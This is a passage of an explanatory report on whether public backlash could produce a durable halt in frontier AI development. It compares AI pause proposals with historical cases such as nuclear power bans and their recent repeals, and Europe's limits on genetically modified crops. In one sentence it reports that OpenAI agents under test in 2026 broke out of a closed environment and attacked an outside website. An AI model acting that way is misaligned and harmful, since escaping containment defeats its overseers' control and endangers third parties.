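# Can Public Backlash Produce a Durable Halt in Frontier AI Development?

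## What would count as a durable halt, and who expects one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract or hold a conversation because it has learned patterns from a very large body of data rather than following rules written by a programmer. A few companies build these models, at great expense. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some legislators have called for work on more capable models to stop, temporarily or permanently. Public opposition has frozen other technologies for decades, so the demand deserves a serious answer, which depends on exactly what would stop, where, and for how long.

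### How frontier AI is built

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey published that February, divides frontier AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean text, images and sound. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to maths problems. Finally, they deploy it to their own staff or to customers, and each use takes more computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

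Limits on chips would especially constrain pre-training because it needs so much computing power. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question. A rule that covered only pre-training would leave much of the development work unrestricted.

The chips sit in data centres, and few firms control them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI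 estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That concentration would help a government that wanted to stop frontier development. But Epoch AI also found that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a halt that cut off chips would affect many other users.

### What a halt could stop

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes one design in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and monitor chips to check compliance. The regime also restricts some research because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains, a ceiling on compute does not pause progress when better data and algorithms keep extracting more from the same compute. Restricting research is much more intrusive than monitoring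 chips, because it means telling scientists what they may work on and publish.

Others would start with the hardware. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger proposes ending production of chips that can train models and making chips that can only run approved models. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI risks. He thinks the restricted chips would be useless for advancing the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them.

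Banning data centre construction would be a cruder way to halt frontier AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a law expressly ending the ban (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, 2026). Companies could still train models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow the growth of compute without halting frontier AI. A ban on selling new models would leave a similar gap, since a company could still build a model and use it internally.

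### How long, and where

A halt here means a stop to building more capable models, whether through a law, a treaty or a set of rules too strict to meet. It is durable if it lasts at least ten years and has no fixed end date, so that ending it would take a decision.

Several prominent proposals deliberately stop short of a durable halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040, a date set in advance. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", but that he had in mind a limited pause that would slow the work so that safety measures could keep up.

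The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harder to classify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and suspend work on advanced AI until a federal regulator writes safety rules. It would also require the United States to seek agreements with other countries to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. The suspension has no end date, so it could last less than a year or for decades. The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), also from Sanders's office, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".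 A regulator could decide that this covers models not much more capable than today's, or that nothing will meet it for years.

Two proposals clearly aim at a durable halt. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, envisions a halt lasting decades, on the grounds that five years might not be enough to make the technology safe.

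A halt's geographic scope matters as much as its duration. A national halt binds whoever works within one country's borders. An American halt would reach the parent companies of all five developers on Epoch's list but leave Chinese developers free to continue. A global halt needs the agreement, or at least the compliance, of every country that could host frontier development. A national rule can last a long time and still change little elsewhere. For example, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years while the rest of the world kept making them.

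### The forecasts

The best-known estimate is a personal judgement by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date. He thought these limits could range from an outright ban to rules that nobody can satisfy. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual labour for less than $25 per hour of equivalent work. He measured the delay by how much later this AI would arrive than it would have without the limits, so a twelve-year ban that set progress back by only three years would not qualify.

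Barnett did not welcome the prospect. He granted that a long pause would buy time for safety research, but he expected the returns to diminish while the harms grew: lost wealth, delayed cures, and the global surveillance that he thought a pause of more than a few decades would probably require. He also found the case for an AI catastrophe thin, partly because GPT-4, the leading model of the time, seemed to grasp ordinary morality well. That last point is much weaker now, because in 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of a closed environment and attacked an outside website, an episode that Gardels puts at the centre of the current alarm. The worry about surveillance doesn't depend on that point, though AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* partly answers it by arguing that few countries are innovative enough to push a technology forward, and that stopping them from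 inventing something is much easier than stopping everyone else from copying it afterwards.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in the same year that moral stigma could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a moral backlash. Researchers would leave first, he argued, because they are used to prestige and have little practice at being hated, and most of them could move to cybersecurity or computer games if friends, partners and landlords began to shun them. Investors would then withdraw as they came to treat AI the way many already treat tobacco or weapons. Miller was unsure, though, whether the stigma could take hold across billions of people.

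Readers fairly objected that, by the logic of Miller's stigma mechanism, pornography should have got the internet banned. The stigma would also have to take hold in every country with a serious AI industry. Miller answered in 2023 that only the United States had one that mattered. Three years later, *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that there are two leading AI powers, and stigma in the United States would not obviously deter researchers at a laboratory in Hangzhou. Miller does offer a way for a halt to outlast its legislation, since repealing a law does not bring back people who have left the field.

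Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, starts instead from failed attempts to stop technologies. In his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, he counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and finds that all of them spread around the globe despite rulers' efforts to prevent it. One example is printing in Arabic, which the Ottomans tried to hold back. He still wants "containment", which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines to include the power to shut a technology down at any stage. He admits that containment looks impossible but insists that it must be possible. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) lists features that make a technology easier to contain, including a narrow purpose, a stable price, a ready alternative and little strategic value. AI does poorly on all of these but better on one other,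 because chips depend on scarce machines and concentrated expertise.

Historians would find his picture of irresistible waves simplistic, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology. The count of 24 has a more basic problem. A technology is called "general-purpose" because it has spread throughout the economy. One that a government suppressed early would never have made the list, so a perfect record of spread is almost guaranteed.

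In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the arms-control treaties that failed, but forget the machines that nobody built. Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb never got past the design stage, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. Maas adds that when a state drops a promising technology out of fear or principle, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Both errors make technology look more inevitable than it was.

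Maas's survey had about 160 candidate cases when he described it to fellow researchers, and he warned that many needed much further analysis. It corrects Suleyman's list but is biased in the opposite direction, because Maas was looking for cases of restraint. Neither collection shows what share of contested technologies opponents managed to stop. Maas doubts that the history transfers easily to AI. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology promised no profit until late in its development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions weak or absent for AI, though public dislike has grown a good deal since.

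Barnett's view has since hardened. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that bans on a technology "will only delay the inevitable" when it offers large and quick advantages. The Cosmos Institute replied that societies have steered technology before. Specifying how long a halt must last resolves some of this disagreement. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, concludes from research on innovation that policy can do a lot to change when technologies arrive and what form they take, but that the major ones probably arrive eventually. A ten-year halt would be consistent with both conclusions, because it requires only a delay.

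### Judging a historical case

Because the lists settle so little, individual cases need careful reading, and the most common mistake is to misdescribe what stopped. The 1963 test ban treaty ended above-ground nuclear tests by its parties, but they kept building bombs. A ban on one use of a technology is weaker evidence for an AI halt than a ban on developing it. It also matters where a halt applied and how long it lasted. AI Impacts, which keeps its own list of technologies that people may have resisted, qualifies its entries for genetically modified crops and fracking with "in some countries", and has not yet investigated either.

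A technology is also easy to give up if it brings little benefit or has a good substitute. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning is a real counterexample to their thesis, but they point out that it would take many decades to give any country an edge. They say that coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could replace nuclear power at nearly the same cost. Their preferred test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built. Maas's tally of abandoned programmes is some evidence against them here, but it shows only that states can stop a weapon from spreading long after others have invented it.

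The hardest thing to know is whether the technology would have failed on its own. Maas includes the electric car, which held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. He writes that it lost that share because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A reader of the essay found this very hard to believe, objecting that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until lithium-ion cells arrived. Another reader replied that the two explanations are connected: electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking, and if they had been more popular, they might have attracted the investment needed to improve their batteries. The first reader answered that average battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, while nobody had comparably measured the effect of seeming masculine.

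The sceptic has the better of it, and the case has a second defect.

The electric car stalled without a ban or any decision to stop it, and it returned once batteries were good enough. A useful way to test whether a restriction caused a supposed halt is to look at places that never adopted it. If the technology flourished there, the restriction probably caused the halt, but if it languished everywhere, cost or physics is the likelier explanation.

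## How did public opposition stop nuclear power, and why are the bans now being repealed?

A nuclear power station generates electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. The fuel is cheap, but the station costs billions, and its owner has to spend nearly all of that before selling any power. In the early 1970s, planners in many rich countries expected reactors to supply much of their electricity by the end of the century. Then Austria refused to switch on a finished plant, Italy and Germany closed every reactor they had, and American utilities went thirty years without ordering a new one. Since 2025, legislators or voters in Belgium, Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan have moved to undo such restrictions, so some of these cases now show how a halt ends. France and South Korea kept building reactors, and they show what could happen without a halt.

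### From protest to higher costs

Protests against nuclear power began before the accidents usually seen as the start of public opposition. In February 1975 winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and that spring Swiss protesters did the same at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. Neither plant opened. In 1977 police arrested about 1,400 protesters at Seabrook, New Hampshire.

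Accidents then gave these movements a far larger audience. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radiation escaped. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Each was a focusing event, an accident or scandal that suddenly draws public attention to a risk.

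In 1976 voters in seven US states, including California, rejected measures to restrict nuclear power. Opponents did better in court and before regulators. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, required the Atomic Energy Commission to fully review each plant's environmental effects. The ruling delayed licences across the country and gave local groups more to contest. After Three Mile Island, the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and wrote new rules on control rooms, training and emergency planning. It applied many of them to half-built plants, so crews tore out and redid finished work.

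Delay is expensive even when it adds no construction work, because the owner pays interest on borrowed money while the plant earns nothing. Suppose a utility spends a fixed sum evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10 percent, which is lower than interest rates in the United States around 1980. If construction takes twelve years instead of six, the total cost by opening day is about 40 percent higher.

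The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows that public opposition could stop even a finished reactor without a law banning it. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an evacuation plan. In 1983 the surrounding county refused to take part in one, declaring that no safe evacuation was possible. The owner finished the reactor, spending nearly $6 billion on a plant it had first expected to cost less than $100 million. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for a dollar, and the plant never sold electricity commercially.

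Cancellations also made later plants more expensive. Suppliers closed production lines, and experienced engineers and welders retired or changed trades. When Georgia Power and its partners began building two new reactors at their Vogtle site in 2013, they had to train much of the workforce and rebuild the supply chain. They finished in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending around $9 billion. Results like these discourage new investment, so the industry loses its skills again and costs stay high.

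This is a de facto halt, in which cost, delay or refused permits stop a technology without an outright ban. It lasted longer than many bans, partly because there was no single law to repeal. A president who wanted more reactors could sign a bill, but the bill alone would not create the trained workforce needed to build them.

### Bans by vote and by law

European opponents more often won an explicit decision. The main cases differ a good deal in what they stopped.

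| Country | Decision | What it stopped | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, November 1978 | One finished reactor, 0.7 gigawatts | Ban in force, with constitutional rank since 1999 |
| Italy | Referendums, November 1987 and June 2011 | Four reactors, about 1.4 gigawatts, and later plans for new ones | Parliament has approved a return |
| Germany | Three-month moratorium, March 2011, then a law | 17 reactors, about 20 gigawatts | All closed since April 2023 |
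| Switzerland | Referendum, May 2017 | New plants only; about 3 gigawatts still running | Ban in force until at least a vote in February 2027 |

Austria's ban followed the narrowest vote and has lasted the longest. In 1978, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the finished plant at Zwentendorf to a referendum, expecting to win, and hinted that he might resign if he lost. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of under 30,000 votes, and some of them probably cared more about removing Kreisky than about the reactor. He stayed and won the next election. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, months before the Three Mile Island accident, so the ban did not depend on an accident. The owners maintained the plant until 1985 in the hope of a second vote, but Chernobyl ended any serious chance of one a year later.

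In Italy's 1987 referendum, voters struck down three legal provisions, including the state's power to impose a nuclear site on an unwilling town and its payments to towns that accepted one. The vote didn't formally ban nuclear power, but the government responded by adopting a five-year moratorium and shutting the reactors that were still running. They stayed shut after the moratorium ended. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed legislation in 2009 to bring nuclear power back, but in another referendum three months after Fukushima, about 94 percent of those voting rejected the plan.

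Germany went faster. A centre-left government had legislated a gradual phase-out in 2002, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Days after Fukushima, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that took the seven oldest reactors offline; an eighth was already idle. About 250,000 people marched against nuclear power in late March, and the next day the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a state government for the first time. In June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by 2022. The last three, with about 4 gigawatts of capacity, ran until 15 April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. Courts later ruled that the moratorium had been unlawful at one plant, Biblis, but its reactors stayed closed. The state eventually agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in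 compensation for the phase-out.

Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1990 and refused to renew it in 2003, after it had lapsed. Utilities applied to build new reactors in 2008, but the government suspended the applications after Fukushima. In 2017, 58.2 percent of voters approved an energy law that banned new construction but allowed existing reactors to run for as long as the regulator considers them safe.

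A temporary stop can become permanent, as in Italy and Germany, or expire. The original end date was a poor predictor of which would happen. The German moratorium became permanent because an election and a large protest movement immediately followed it, and because Merkel could return to a phase-out plan that earlier politicians had negotiated.

Sweden shows why a vote to end nuclear power should not be counted as a halt. After a referendum in 1980, parliament resolved to close all the country's reactors by 2010. Governments closed two for political reasons, and in 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to allow replacements. Owners later shut four more because the reactors were losing money, and six are still running.

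### How much of this did opponents cause?

A rival explanation is that nuclear power was already failing as a business. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year until 1973, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shock, growth fell by more than half. Borrowing became expensive, and later natural gas became cheap. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the cancellations began well before Three Mile Island.

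The cost data partly support this. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. They found that costs rose by roughly 23 percent a year for American reactors begun around 1967 to 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For reactors still under construction at the time of the accident, costs rose more slowly, by 5 to 10 percent a year, but from a much higher level, and the most expensive plants cost several times as much as the cheapest. The accident can't explain the increase that came before it. But opponents had been in court since the start of the 1970s, and overnight costs exclude much of the expense that delays cause.

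Safety rules were only part of the reason American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for over half the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of this supervision existed to satisfy regulators, and some was the result of bad management. The two are hard to separate in cost records, because a crew waiting for a revised drawing costs the same whoever caused the revision.

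Cost is a much weaker explanation for Europe's closures. Zwentendorf's owners had already paid for it. Most of Germany's reactors were profitable, and running a finished reactor is usually cheap. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimated that closing the first reactors cost German society €3 to 8 billion a year, mainly because coal plants replaced part of the lost power and their pollution killed people. That estimate depends on how one values lives and how likely one thinks a serious accident is, and German voters in 2011 were unwilling to call one unlikely. Still, the estimate makes it very hard to argue that the market would have closed those plants anyway.

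Public opposition alone closed working plants in Germany and kept a completed one from opening in Austria. In the United States, it made the nuclear industry's economic decline steeper and longer. The American halt required both opposition and economic decline, so it is a weaker precedent for using protest to stop a technology with booming demand.

### Why France kept building

France had protests too. In July 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, at the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville. A fierce local campaign stopped a plant planned for Plogoff in Brittany. François Mitterrand cancelled it after becoming president in 1981, but he continued most of the rest of the nuclear programme.

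France had little oil or gas and its coal mines were declining, so the oil shock hit it hard. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a rapid expansion of nuclear power. EDF, the state-owned electricity monopoly, borrowed with government backing and ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from a single supplier. Local inquiries could advise but seldom stop a project, courts rarely intervened, and no government held a national referendum. By the end of the 1990s France had 58 of these reactors, which had a capacity of about 63 gigawatts and supplied roughly three-quarters of its electricity.

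French opponents had fewer ways to block a nuclear plant than Americans or Austrians did, and their government saw no good alternative to nuclear power. Both mattered, since a state with abundant coal might have been less determined to override opponents.

Standard designs did not make French reactors cheaper over time. Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) estimated that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled over the programme. The national audit court's 2012 figures suggest that it roughly doubled, from about €1,070 for the first plant to €2,060 for one of the last. Either way, France avoided the worst American overruns. Lovering and colleagues found that South Korea's costs fell as it kept building similar plants.

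Then France stopped ordering, mainly because it had more capacity than it needed. EDF began its next reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. It cost about €13 billion, four times the first estimate. EDF had lost much of its experience without any ban, so it seems that a long enough gap in orders can by itself start the cycle of lost skills and high costs.

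### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

Belgium passed a law in 2003 that barred new reactors and required existing ones to close after forty years. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep two of them running for an extra decade. On 15 May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two other reactors still closed that autumn, because the repeal allowed them to run but there was no plan to keep them running. Their owner, the French company Engie, had lost interest in nuclear power, and in 2026 the government planned to nationalise the plants.

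On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a bill allowing a return to nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51 with seven abstentions (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The lower house had passed it in June by 155 to 86. It is an enabling law, which means parliament has set the principles and the government has twelve months to write the detailed decrees on construction, waste and dismantling (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). The law does not authorise any plants or choose any sites.

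Switzerland's 2017 ban on new nuclear plants is still in force, although parliament voted to lift it on 18 June 2026 and headlines such as News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reported it as lifted. Blackburn's *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026) explains that a new law must go to a popular vote if opponents collect 50,000 valid signatures within 100 days of its publication. Opponents handed in 131,793, according to their campaign's announcement, Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* confirms that the vote will take place on 28 February 2027. If voters reject the repeal, the ban will remain.

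Three days before the final vote, the lower house of parliament sent the bill back to the government by 100 votes to 97, according to *Das Parlament weist das KKW-Dossier an den Bundesrat zurück* (2026), a press release about a new pro-nuclear group. The upper house refused to accept the delay, Bulleri reported in *Nationalrat wieder am Zug*, and the lower house then narrowly gave way. The bill allows a new plant only if its backers have secured the funding.

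Taiwan's government legislated a phase-out after the Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election with a promise of a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Voters struck down the legal deadline in a 2018 referendum, but ministers refused to extend any reactor's life, and the last one shut in May 2025. On 28 November 2026, Taiwanese voters backed nuclear power and an end to the nuclear-free policy by 7,434,677 votes to 4,557,768, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The yes votes made up about 62 percent of those cast for either side and were well above the required quarter of all eligible voters.

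The timing of the vote mattered as well as public opinion. In August 2025 a referendum on restarting the Maanshan plant also won a clear majority, but too few people voted for it to pass. The 2026 vote coincided with local elections, after a change in the law described in Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). Turnout more than doubled, to 62.79 percent. In *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, Wu (2026) quotes the political scientist Wei-hao Huang, who saw little public discussion of the issue and thought supporters of the opposition Kuomintang had driven the result.

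The vote does not by itself restart any reactor, and World Nuclear News notes that it does not automatically repeal the phase-out objective in Taiwanese law. The cabinet insists on assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus before any reactor runs. The government could use the last condition to delay a restart for as long as it wants. Maanshan's owner submitted a restart plan in March 2026, and the refurbished plant could be running in about two years.

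### What changed

Energy security is a major reason for the repeals. Italy and Taiwan import most of their fuel, and the invasion of Ukraine showed Europeans how expensive it could be to depend on one supplier. Meloni's government cites the war, climate targets and rising electricity demand. Taiwan's opposition parties argued that reactors would keep supply stable and prices affordable. Climate policy has also made it harder to defend replacing nuclear power with coal, as Austria did. But the Swiss Greens say that new reactors would sabotage renewable energy, which they regard as the faster way to cut emissions.

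AI is part of the new demand. The Kuomintang tied its referendum to the power needs of AI and chipmaking, and the Italian government mentions data centres. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019 because it was unprofitable, so that its owner could restart it.

Memory of nuclear accidents has also faded. In a June 2026 poll reported by ABC News, about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, with support strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. A Swiss online poll in 2024 found 53 percent in favour of lifting the ban, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). These majorities are slim, and a single accident could erase them, just as Fukushima ended Berlusconi's nuclear plans. But they show that hostility strong enough to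 pass a ban may not last a generation. The repeals have also depended on who held power, except in Belgium, where the vote was lopsided. The Swiss energy minister belongs to the Swiss People's Party, which pushed hardest for repeal, and in Taiwan the opposition controls the legislature.

### Repeal is not construction

None of the four has begun a new reactor as a result. Italy's government wants small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Industry estimates put one 300-megawatt unit at €3 to 6 billion, or €10,000 to 20,000 per kilowatt. Flamanville cost roughly €10,000 per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. No company in Europe has shown that it can run small modular reactors commercially at scale. Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, told the Associated Press that the new rules would mostly show how little private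 investors want to build. Italy also has no permanent storage site for the waste from its first nuclear programme.

Swiss utilities seem to want the option of building new nuclear plants without any plan to use it. BKW belongs to the business alliance campaigning to lift the ban, yet its head of production told the press in October that new plants are "not realistic" under today's conditions. She put the cost towards the upper end of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs, according to Nein zu neuen AKW, which opposes new plants. Blunschi reports in *Selbst die Strombranche hat wenig Verständnis für die AKW-Debatte* that the industry is counting on renewables. The alliance stresses that repeal would only allow someone to propose a project.

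A halt in nuclear power can last a decade or more after the ban is repealed, but an owner can restart or extend an existing reactor fairly quickly if nobody has dismantled it. All of Japan's reactors were idle by September 2013. By the end of 2025 their owners had brought 14 back, while no utility had started building a new plant. A halt in frontier AI would probably end more like Japan's than Italy's. Training a model is faster than building a reactor, so companies that kept their chips and staff could resume soon after a repeal. If they had sold the chips and lost the staff, restarting would take longer, though still much less time than building a reactor.

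Several restrictions remain. Austria's ban has constitutional rank, which is a form of entrenchment (a legal or political feature that makes a restriction hard to repeal). Australia has prohibited nuclear power in federal law since the late 1990s, and the opposition coalition that campaigned on building seven plants lost the 2025 election badly. Denmark excluded reactors from its energy planning in 1985 and began to reconsider in 2025. Germany's law still forbids licences for new commercial plants. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a serious mistake, but the owners of the closed plants have been dismantling them, and in October 2025 they blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, formerly one of the country's largest nuclear plants.

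## Why did limits on modified crops and supersonic flight last for decades?

Countries that closed their nuclear reactors still needed electricity, which eventually led them to reconsider the closures. Europeans who rejected genetically modified food and Americans who rejected sonic booms gave up much less, because shoppers could still buy ordinary maize and soya and travellers could still take ordinary jets. Both restrictions lasted for decades without constitutional protection. Then, in June 2026, the European Union adopted a looser law for some new crops, and less than two weeks later the American aviation regulator proposed repealing its ban on supersonic flight over land.

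### How Europe stopped approving new crops

The modified crops of the 1990s were mostly transgenic, meaning they carried DNA from another species. Most either tolerated a weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds, or made their own insecticide. Both traits saved farmers money or work but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit.

Modified American soya first reached European ports in the autumn of 1996, a few months after British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. That scandal ruined the credibility of officials who vouched for food, even though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Greenpeace activists met the ships carrying the soya. In January 1998 members of the Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, destroyed a store of modified maize seed at Nérac. The next year Greenpeace volunteers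 cut down a trial field in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them.

British shoppers were at first willing to buy modified food. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a purée made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than the alternative, and it sold well. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the two supermarkets dropped the purée after intense press coverage in early 1999. Most large British chains soon removed modified ingredients from their own products too. This cost them little because suppliers could still find unmodified soya and maize, and no chain wanted to be the last one selling what newspapers called Frankenstein food.

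Governments also turned against modified crops. A company needed European consent to sell one. If national experts could not agree, the decision went to ministers, and if ministers deadlocked, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the crop itself. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The five had enough votes to do so, and the Commission chose not to override them. The halt was de facto, since no law announced it. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives a rough guess that protests made the halt 30 to 50 percentage points more likely.

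The labelling rules, which took effect in April 2004, required a label on food made from modified crops, even refined oil with no detectable altered DNA. They exempted accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent. A month later the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, formally ending the freeze. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, so few shoppers ever had to make the choice that officials had said it would give them.

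### A trade victory with little effect

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between its members. American officials estimated that their farmers were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that six countries had banned particular crops without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and the EU did not appeal.

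The complainants had won on the issue of delay, so the EU could comply by processing applications again, which it was already doing. The most a winning country can do at the WTO is put tariffs on the loser's exports, up to roughly the value of the trade it has lost. It cannot make anyone buy its goods. The United States reserved the right to impose tariffs, then put it on hold in 2008. Canada and Argentina settled in return for regular talks. Supermarkets remained free to stock what they liked, since trade law binds only governments.

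National governments also resisted lifting the limits on modified crops. In March 2009 the European Commission asked ministers to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing a modified maize, but 22 of the 27 EU countries voted against it. Companies eventually lost patience. The German firm BASF waited 13 years for permission to grow a potato that made starch for industry, got it in 2010 and abandoned the product in 2012. Monsanto withdrew most of its pending applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013. The EU has not approved another transgenic crop for cultivation since that potato.

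In 2015 the EU made the national bans much easier to defend. Under the earlier rules, a government needed new evidence of risk to ban an approved crop, and the WTO panel had found the governments' evidence inadequate. The new directive lets a government refuse cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social effects, or ask the company to exclude the country from its application. By October of that year, 17 countries and parts of two others had opted out.

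### The exception for animal feed

European farm animals eat modified soya. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, most of it modified and much of it from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. Feed that contains modified crops carries a label, but the meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it do not. Most European shoppers therefore buy food that depends on modified crops without being told so on the packet.

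In 2015 the European Commission proposed letting governments refuse imports of modified food and feed, as they could refuse cultivation. The European Parliament rejected the idea by 577 votes to 75, partly because livestock farmers had no other affordable source of protein on that scale. The exemption for imports probably helped the ban on growing modified crops survive, because pig and poultry farmers, who had more to lose from a complete ban than almost anyone else in Europe, had no reason to fight one that spared their feed.

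Few growers lost out from Europe's limits on modified crops. The one modified crop still grown in Europe, an insect-resistant maize, is planted almost entirely in Spain, where a caterpillar called the corn borer does serious damage. The same seed would have saved farmers much less in cooler countries.

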